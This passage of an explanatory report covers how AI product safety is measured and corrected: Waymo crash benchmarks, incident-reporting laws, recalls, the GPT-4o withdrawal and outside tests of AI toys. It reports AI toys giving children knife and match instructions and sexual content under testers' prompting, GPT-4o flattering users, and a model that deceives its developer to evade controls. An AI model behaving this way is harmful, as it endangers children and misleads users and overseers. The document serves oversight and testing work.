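Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a benchmark of 169, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. Jang analysed more severe rear-end crashes, mostly involving Waymo's cars, and found that the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every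 eight times another vehicle hit it.

Waymo staff developed these methods in a series of peer-reviewed papers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds.

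IIHS reached a similar result without Waymo's analysts. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it counted 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own estimate. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

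Insurance claims provide a separate check, because the injured person decides whether to file one. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with a baseline of more than 500,000 claims from human drivers. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* lists nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims for Waymo, 88% and 92% below the baseline. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. The study counts claims against Waymo's liability insurance, so it mostly leaves out crashes that were clearly someone else's fault.

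The insurance study also compares Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 that have modern safety technology, which addresses the objection that average drivers are too easy to beat because many have old cars. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars. No similar comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

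### What Tesla and other operators publish

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) examines the conclusion that the system is about seven times safer than average drivers, based on published figures of about 1.5 million miles per minor collision with the system and about 0.23 million for average drivers. That comparison is between newer cars and a population that includes many older ones without safety technology. Drivers also choose when to use the system, and they sometimes prevent crashes by taking over. The figures measure a person and a machine working together, so they can't show how safely the machine would drive alone.

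A better benchmark would be the same Tesla models driven by similar owners on similar roads with the system off. Tesla would have to publish mileage by type of road for outsiders to make that comparison. The federal crash reports can't replace that mileage data. Tesla accounts for most of the reports about driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to the size of its fleet and not necessarily to a higher risk per mile.

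Operators of driverless cars have to report crashes but not miles. IIHS says Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for other companies' robotaxis, including Tesla's. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, but without the miles these numbers can't show which was safer.

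Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, depending on the definitions used. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. However, a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still have far too many of them. Waymo also accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes in the data, so the result is weak evidence about its competitors.

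### Do fewer crashes serve the public?

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates. Whether robotaxis benefit the public also depends on several things that the crash rate doesn't measure.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out harm its cars cause without contact, because it includes only crashes in which something touches the car. If a motorist swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a tree, the crash doesn't count, and neither does the delay if a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. Waymo replies that police data treat human drivers the same way, which is a good defence of the comparison. But driverless cars may cause such harm more often than people do, and even a fair comparison of collisions would miss the difference. Cities could count blocked emergency vehicles separately.

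Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. They were involved in about half of the driverless crashes in Jang's analysis. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, compared with 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied cars, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its benchmark comparison counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car is empty. This reply is convincing because airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

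Robotaxis may also add traffic. Waymo miscalculates when it argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. If its cars crash 80% less often per mile, five Waymo miles carry the same risk as one human-driven mile, so a ride that replaces a car journey is safer unless it takes at least five times as many miles, including the empty ones. But a ride that replaces a trip on a bus that would have run anyway adds some risk, however short it is. The effect on the public therefore depends on what passengers would otherwise have done, which crash reports don't record.

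Injuries can also fall on average while some people benefit little or become less safe. Waymo's injury reductions range from 48% for rear-end crashes to 97% for single-vehicle ones, so people who drive behind its cars seem to benefit less than those who ride in them. Injuries did not increase for any of the crash types it lists. Waymo publishes its mileage and the human crash data for small areas of each city, so researchers could look for neighbourhoods that have become more dangerous.

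### When old miles stop counting

Waymo combines all its driverless miles into one safety record, although it has changed its software many times. It argues that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that the most recent miles dominate anyway. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of how to insure fleets that move into new conditions, gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles in four cities. Waymo drove another 92 million miles in those cities over the next six months, about 35% of the new total.

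At that pace, roughly 15 million miles a month, human drivers would have about 58 injury crashes and three serious ones each month. Waymo could detect a large rise in injuries from a faulty update within weeks. A month without a serious injury would be just enough to show that a new version is safer than human drivers. Equally strong evidence on deaths would take about 19 months without one, and by then Waymo would probably have replaced the software again. For rare disasters, the company has to rely on tests before release.

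A faulty update can affect every car at once, whereas one driver's drunkenness doesn't impair other drivers. The mileage calculation assumes that crashes are independent, so it understates the chance of several deaths in the same week. A correction or recall can also reach every car quickly, an advantage human drivers don't have.

Miles driven in one place are also weaker evidence of safety in another. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed out that Waymo drives only on pre-mapped urban roads. Its main cities also get hardly any snow. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides separate human benchmarks for freeways, but Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles to use them.

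### Who supplies the evidence

Five Waymo employees wrote the freeway benchmarks, and the company has also written or helped to write most of the other studies of its safety. It supplies the mileage that IIHS used and writes the crash descriptions that outside researchers read. These descriptions can influence an analysis. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to determine from operators' accounts which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang concluded that the operators' framing had influenced the model's answers, and used the contact data instead.

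Waymo's defence is that it publishes its data for anyone to reanalyse, and that federal law requires it to report its crashes. The large gap between its injury rate and that of human drivers is also reassuring. To hide a rate as high as theirs, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold or leave out about 840 injury crashes, many of which would have involved police, hospitals or lawyers. A smaller distortion is possible, so the finding that Waymo's rate is lower deserves more trust than the exact percentages. Requiring every operator to report its miles would improve the data cheaply. IIHS president David Harkey said the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

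### Other products with a human benchmark

Few AI products have safety data as good as Waymo's. Comparing a product with people requires a count of how often the product is used, an event that is recorded no matter who or what did the work, and the rate of that event when people handle similar cases. Software that reads breast scans comes close to meeting these requirements. A hospital knows how many scans the software has read, later diagnoses reveal many of the missed cancers, and radiologists can read the same scans for comparison. Banks can do something similar with card fraud detection, because customers dispute payments they didn't make.

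The comparison is harder in lending, because a bank can't learn whether the people it rejects would have repaid their loans. A company that offers medical advice through a chatbot can count conversations, but it rarely learns what happened to the patients, and nobody knows how often a friend's medical advice does harm. The comparison is harder still for the maker of a talking teddy bear, which could count dangerous answers per thousand conversations, because no one records how often babysitters give such answers.

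## Reporting incidents and correcting the product

The maker of a talking bear has no human benchmark for it, but can learn from each mistake the bear makes. Suppose a mother reports that the bear told her four-year-old daughter where to look for matches. This is an incident even though the girl never found any, because near-misses count.

Staff first triage the complaint, which means deciding how urgent it is. They ask how bad the result could have been, whether other bears could give the same answer tonight, and how many bears there are. A risk of fire in 20,000 homes goes ahead of fifty complaints about lost internet connections. Somebody also has to save the log straight away, before the company routinely deletes it.

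Investigators then try to reproduce the fault. Suppose they ask a bear with no earlier conversation the same question 100 times and get one bad answer, but get 30 bad answers in another 100 tries when they first replay the girl's whole afternoon of conversation. The length of the conversation evidently matters. They discover that the toy sends the model only the most recent messages, so by the time she asks, the model no longer receives the instruction never to discuss fire.

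The company can block the subject with a filter that evening, then repair the software so that it sends the instructions with every message. It should add the girl's conversation, without her name, to the offline evaluation that every later version has to pass. Programmers call this a regression test because it catches old faults that return. The new tests should also cover knives and medicines late in long conversations, since a bear that had lost all its other safety instructions would still pass a test about matches alone.

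The toymaker should also tell the model developer, because other toymakers may have made the same mistake. Rao and colleagues list a lack of shared information about incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring.

### Who must report, and how quickly

A public reporting system gathers incidents from many companies, so it can reveal patterns that no single company would see. A well-developed example is the US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, which covers 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). If the automated system was on during a crash or in the 30 seconds before it, the company has five days to report the crash when someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars, the five-day rule also covers crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and companies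 report many smaller crashes monthly.

An allegation in a lawsuit or a newspaper is enough to start the reporting period, so a company can't wait until it has verified the facts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo notified the agency the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed.

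The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for much longer and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but could kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again.

Newer laws deal with AI specifically. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) sets out the deadlines in the EU AI Act and in California's SB 53, a law on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones). *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the deadlines in New York's equivalent. The table compares these duties with two voluntary collections.

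| System | Who must report | What | How fast | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | Crashes with automation in use | 5 days if serious, otherwise monthly | NHTSA |
| FDA device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Manufacturers usually 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; hospitals 10 working days | The FDA, the manufacturer or both |
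| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours | State regulators |
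| AI Incident Database | Nobody, but anyone may | Harm or near-harm involving AI | No deadline | A public database |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | Harms and hazards in the news | No deadline | A public website |

As of December 2026, the crash order, the FDA's rules and SB 53 apply, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, but it has little to apply to for now because a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under a separate duty.

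The AI laws would do little about the bear and the matches. California's definition of an incident covers events such as the theft of a frontier model that leads to death or injury. Elsewhere there is often no duty to report incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 records on incident reporting, 78 of which mark a missing rule. Only three provisions set both a deadline and a penalty for missing it. The United Kingdom had 44 provisions across the areas of AI governance that the study examined, but only two on reporting serious incidents.

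### Why counts mislead

Suppose the toymaker improves its filters, sells many more bears, and adds a "report a problem" button to the parents' app.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2 million | 8 million |
| Incidents | 40 | 80 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 20 | 10 |
| Share of incidents that parents report | 10% | 30% |
| Reports received | 4 | 24 |

Incidents doubled while the rate halved, because children talked to the bears four times as much. Reports rose sixfold, because parents also became three times as likely to report an incident. In general,

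reports = amount of use × incidents per use × share reported,

so reports grew by 4 × ½ × 3 = 6. Somebody who sees only the reports can't tell whether the bear has become more dangerous or the complaints button is working. The number of incidents still matters, since 80 families had a bad experience instead of 40, but it answers a different question from whether the bear has improved.

The voluntary databases also depend heavily on news coverage, so they are likely to miss harm that happens in private or in a country where few journalists cover technology. They may also miss repeated incidents, because journalists will cover the first talking bear that discusses knives but probably not the fiftieth. The databases differ in what they count, too. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, use different definitions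 and reporting methods.

Mandatory reports are more complete, but their number changes with the rules. The current crash order took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. It no longer requires operators to report most cases in which another vehicle bumps a driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage, so the count would fall even if the cars drove as before. NHTSA also says some companies mislabelled driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, or the reverse, in earlier reports.

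NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism not designed for comparing companies. In May 2026 it declined to add fleet mileage to the reports, arguing that this would change the programme's focus and burden. The argument about focus is reasonable if the aim is to spot defects, because one alarming report can justify an investigation whatever the mileage. But the argument about burden seems weak for driverless fleets, since NHTSA estimates that companies already spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, and a robotaxi operator knows how far its cars have driven.

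### Reporting flaws before anyone is hurt

A flaw is a weakness that could cause harm, whether or not it has. PIRG's testers found one when they got the bear Kumma to explain where to find knives, though no child was harmed in the test. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, which is too late for flaws like this. The main exception is SB 53's rule on a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

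Waiting for harm before reporting an incident makes little sense when the developer can't see the harm. If a chatbot helps somebody with a biological weapon, the developer may have a record of the conversation but won't know what the person does next. The study proposes reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the cause and the result.

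NHTSA rejected a suggestion that companies report near-misses, again because of the burden. Without such reports, dangerous driving can go unreported. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, but the crash order required no reports because the cars didn't hit anything. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for opening an investigation. A sensible compromise would be to require reports of only a few dangerous kinds of near-miss, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

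Outsiders find many flaws, but they may be afraid to report them. A company's terms of use may forbid the sort of testing that reveals a flaw, so a researcher who comes forward risks losing an account or facing a lawsuit. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, suggest three remedies, drawing on long practice in software security:

1. Researchers would use a standard report that gives the system and its version, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and estimates how serious it is. They would also follow agreed rules of conduct.
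2. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Lawyers call such a promise a safe harbour.
3. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it may affect, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others.

PIRG's discovery shows why the third proposal matters. FoloToy needed to know what PIRG had found, and so did OpenAI and every other toymaker that used the same model.

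A researcher who breaks the rules of conduct loses the safe harbour's protection. This addresses most of the concern a company might have about protecting people who publish instructions for an attack or read strangers' conversations. The number of reports is a harder problem, because somebody still has to read each one, even if a standard form makes it quicker to sort. OpenAI already has trouble keeping up with conversations that its own classifiers flag.

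### Ways to correct a product

Changing the standing instructions is usually the fastest correction. OpenAI did this within hours when its April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter people. Adding a filter is nearly as quick. Neither changes the model, so users may find wording that gets past them. A filter that blocks talk of matches may also block a harmless question about birthday candles.

A rollback removes a fault that a recent update introduced, but it also removes the update's improvements, and it can't fix a fault that was there from the beginning. Retraining can change the model's tendencies, but it takes longer and may create new faults.

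A company can sometimes limit where its product works until it has a proper fix. In spring 2026, Waymo had a fault that could make its cars drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA reports that the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software. When its cars were at risk of entering closed construction zones at speed, Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. Such limits mean the company gives fewer rides, but they protect people during the weeks when engineers are still working on a fix.

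A recall is a formal, public correction of a safety defect. The owner of an ordinary car gets a letter and takes the car to a garage. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so a recall is useful mainly because it forces the company to put the cause, the dates and the remedy on record, where others can check them.

Withdrawing a product ends its use, as long as copies already sold also stop working. Compensation is for harm that no update can undo. When a macro written by ChatGPT deleted a user's spreadsheet data, a better model would not have restored the data, and a refund of one month's subscription might have covered very little of the loss.

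### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how a harmless feature became dangerous. The cars' software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software then determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

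The first known case, which Waymo's field monitoring picked up, happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed the report, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

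That was a fairly quick response, but cars kept passing school buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 violations. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, and the five violations don't prove that the fix failed.

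A case from January is harder to explain that way. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

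The November update had changed how the software weighed waiting against blocking a bus, but in this incident a person gave the software a wrong answer. Simulating the driving software alone could miss this kind of error, even if the software passed every test. Waymo would also have to test its assistants, for example by mixing recordings of school buses into their work and measuring how often they answer wrongly.

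Five human drivers passed the same bus, and Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps judge how much danger the cars add, but it is a weak excuse for not correcting a fault that Waymo can fix in its whole fleet.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

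Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that time, and a car can break the law without getting a citation, as happened on 22 September.

Waymo could have made a first check of its remedy much sooner. Its 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If citations had continued at that rate, the chance of two ordinary school weeks without one would have been only about 3%. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car remained stopped until the bus's signals were off. This share doesn't depend on school holidays, fleet size or whether anyone was watching, and publishing it would let outsiders see whether the remedy had worked.

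### Withdrawing GPT-4o

A fix can leave the danger in place, and removing a product can hurt the people who relied on it. For example, OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

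On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced the final withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, set for about two weeks later, on 13 February. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the date and says the model would remain available to developers. The company said that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

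The service had more than 900 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. The share was small partly because OpenAI had made another model the default and restored the old one only for subscribers.

There was a safety case for retiring GPT-4o, though OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company had already listed less emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. By September 2025, ChatGPT was also switching some sensitive conversations to another model, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. Keeping GPT-4o for the users most attached to it would have left it available to the people it might harm most.

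The evidence of their distress comes mainly from their posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business said its removal without notice was a huge blow. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to protest in public. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found similar complaints, along with doubts that the newer models were adequate replacements. Neither study can show how common such feelings were among all users or how long they lasted.

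Research on companion apps suggests that at least some of the grief is real. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that when Replika removed erotic roleplay, its users reacted with more sadness, and more often said they had lost their companion's whole personality, than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

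Changes meant to protect people can cause the same distress. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls Character.AI's ban on minors a much-needed intervention, but notes that several users described it as "absolute hell".

A company should plan a product's withdrawal as carefully as its launch, because losing the product can distress users. Their distress doesn't prove that the company was wrong to withdraw it. Somebody who has to give up gambling may be miserable too, but the dependence may have harmed them more. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), people's responses depend partly on how final they think the change is and how much control they feel they have over it. A company can give notice, let people save their conversations, offer the old and new models side by side for a while, and direct anyone in distress to human help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that no major companion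 platform has built a deliberate ending into its product.

An abrupt withdrawal may also push people towards something less safe. Days before the deadline, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* on attempts to replace the model at home. Someone who rebuilds a companion through the developer API loses ChatGPT's alerts to parents and its switch to another model in sensitive conversations.

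OpenAI could have measured how withdrawing GPT-4o from ChatGPT affected people. Since everyone was going to lose the model anyway, the company could have randomly chosen who lost it in February and who lost it in April, then asked both groups in March about their mood, their sleep and how often they saw friends. If the first group was doing worse, the company would still have had time to arrange better support for the second.

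## Tests and audits by outsiders

OpenAI could have measured how losing GPT-4o affected people because it controlled who lost the model and when. Outsiders have no such control, and most can't see the logs. Their access largely determines what they can find out, and it ranges from products a reporter can buy in a shop to an auditor's right to question the engineers.

| Access | How outsiders use it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
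|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the product | Talk to it, watch what it records, read the small print | That the version on sale can fail in a certain way | How often real users meet the failure |
| Test accounts or matched applicants | Invent users who differ in one respect | That the system treats those users differently | Which part of the system is responsible |
| Data donated by users | Collect feeds, prices or chats from volunteers | What the system showed real people | What it showed everyone else |
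| Company data | Analyse logs and outcomes | How common a problem is among all users | Whether the company left anything out |
| The model and the staff | Run tests inside the company, read its documents, interview employees | What the company knew and how it decided | Whether anyone else would reach the same finding |

### What each kind of access can show

If testers buy a product from an ordinary shop, the maker can't send them a specially prepared sample. Testers can also find out some things without talking to the product. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that PIRG found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models. Other toys, including the BubblePal, ran on Google's Gemini, although Google's terms prohibit its use in products for under-18s.

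Comparing matched job applicants can reveal discrimination that no single applicant could detect. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to nearly 5,000 invented CVs and sent them in response to about 1,300 American job advertisements. CVs with names common among white Americans got a callback 9.65% of the time, against 6.45% for names common among Black Americans. Because the names were random, differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. The same method works when software reads the CVs first, but then the researchers can't tell whether the software or the recruiter rejected an applicant.

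Volunteers can donate data from their real use of a product, and some have shared their Twitter feeds and Instacart prices with researchers. A company can make such research difficult. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were sharing the political ads they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Researchers without volunteers can still replay public chats, such as those in WildChat.

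Company data cover many more people, but outsiders have to trust that the data are complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not identify. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. Without that report, the mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

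Auditors who can question staff may learn that a company knew about a fault and sold the product anyway, which nobody could discover by testing the product alone. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off. An outside auditor may not get critical information, while an internal one may have a conflict of interest.

### What testers got out of AI toys

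Nearly all the public evidence about AI toys comes from people who bought them. PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report and bought six of them on Amazon, according to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026). PIRG's researchers held long conversations with the toys.

Daily Voice reports that GoLabs' $120 panda gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained step by step how to light a match. The Alilo bunny gave directions to bleach and batteries, as well as the explicit sexual advice it had given the year before. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while its Minor Mode, which is supposed to prevent new photos, was on. That last finding is especially hard for a company to dispute because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of whether an answer suits a child.

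NBC News tested three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys the same month. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the worst, Contixo's Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for children as young as three. The cat told the reporters about massacres in graphic detail and defined gang rape. The Smile Leizi kept switching from English to Mandarin. Fitkol's B.B. Hue rabbit, sold as an educational toy, misspelled "apple" and "playground".

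In Britain, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children had an adult talk to a plush AI chatbot bunny as a young child would. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, on the news site Byline Times, that its answers included a suggestion that the child could consent to being touched for pleasure. Campaigners had found at least 28 AI toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing, and the government began an investigation.

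The BBC found a different kind of fault in a toy that gave a self-harm warning in the middle of a conversation about human reproduction, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* (2026). A tester who counted only forbidden answers would have scored this as a success because the toy refused, but the warning could frighten a small child who asks where babies come from.

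### What a handful of conversations can prove

Testing ten toys over a few afternoons can disprove a seller's claim, even though it covers only a small part of the market and a tiny fraction of what children will say to the toys. The seller of the Pixie-Paw promised "safe roleplay", and one graphic account of a massacre is enough to show that the toy didn't reliably provide that.

Outside tests are much better at showing that a fault exists than at measuring how common it is. If a toy gives one bad answer to 20 prompts, its true rate on prompts like these could be anywhere from about one in 800 to one in four, with 95% confidence. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, found that 27% of the outputs in its toy tests were inappropriate for children. That figure is useful for comparing toys given the same prompts, but not for estimating how often a child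 will hear something inappropriate, because testers deliberately ask about risky subjects.

The wording of a prompt also affects what a finding means. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a toy that repeated a request for a child to jump off a balcony. A toy that repeats a dangerous sentence is unfit for toddlers, but a toy that produced one unprompted would be much more alarming. Outside testers should therefore publish whole conversations, so that readers can see how much prompting an answer took.

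Few three-year-olds will ask the cat about massacres, but an older sibling might. Parents may learn more about everyday use from the less shocking results. The rabbit makes spelling mistakes without being provoked, so a child learning to read would quickly come across them.

Observing children with the toys takes longer than having adults test them, but adults don't have to guess what children would say. Researchers at the University of Cambridge spent a year observing children under five with generative AI toys. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) says the toys could support language development, but often misunderstood children, were poor at pretend play and reacted inappropriately to their emotions. Tests that only check what a toy says about dangers such as knives and matches would miss these faults.

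Small samples are especially useful for repeating a test after a company promises a fix. Suppose a bear used to fail in half of all long conversations. Five good conversations in a row would be strong evidence of improvement, because they would happen only 3% of the time if the fault were still as common. They would be weak evidence that the bear is now safe, since a fault that appears in one conversation in 20 would be absent from all five 77% of the time. PIRG's finding that Kumma now cuts off inappropriate conversations is therefore better evidence that the bear has improved than that it is safe. FoloToy also knew what PIRG had asked the year before, so it could have prepared for similar questions.

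### From single listings to an approval rule

Retailers responded to these tests much faster than governments did. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Pixie-Paw after NBC contacted them. Amazon was still selling it on 17 November, when Tangermann wrote about the tests. Within days, however, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) listed Amazon among the retailers that had pulled flagged toys. Smile withdrew some of its own toys, citing "unintended language switching". Contixo and Fitkol did not answer NBC's emails.

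Removing one listing can have little effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), the British bunny came back to Amazon after 48 hours under a different seller, and Amazon removed it again. A year earlier, when OpenAI cut off FoloToy, Landymore found in *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* that other bears using OpenAI's models were still on sale.

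In a letter on 23 November, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys to children (Verghese, 2026, *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop*). They wanted toys shown to be safe before sale, "not withdrawn one at a time after harm is found". By 3 December, Amazon had removed most AI toys and was requiring brands to get approval before listing any. Amazon also requires approval for fire extinguishers and life jackets, according to TechSpot.

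To win Amazon's approval, a toy needs content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete a child's data. This moves the burden of proof from campaigners to sellers, but how much proof Amazon wants is less clear. For products that need extra screening, it may ask for outside testing, continuing tests or additional liability insurance, depending on the product. Insurance helps pay for harm, but parents can't learn from it whether the filter works in the second hour of a conversation. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told Giella that a few toys had already slipped through, and asked Amazon to make the process transparent.

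Outsiders can test retailers' controls as well as the toys. Walmart told Giella that it blocks children's AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements, yet its online store had offered the Pixie-Paw until reporters called. Testers could also check Amazon's rule by buying approved toys every few months and publishing how many fail.

### Naming companies in public

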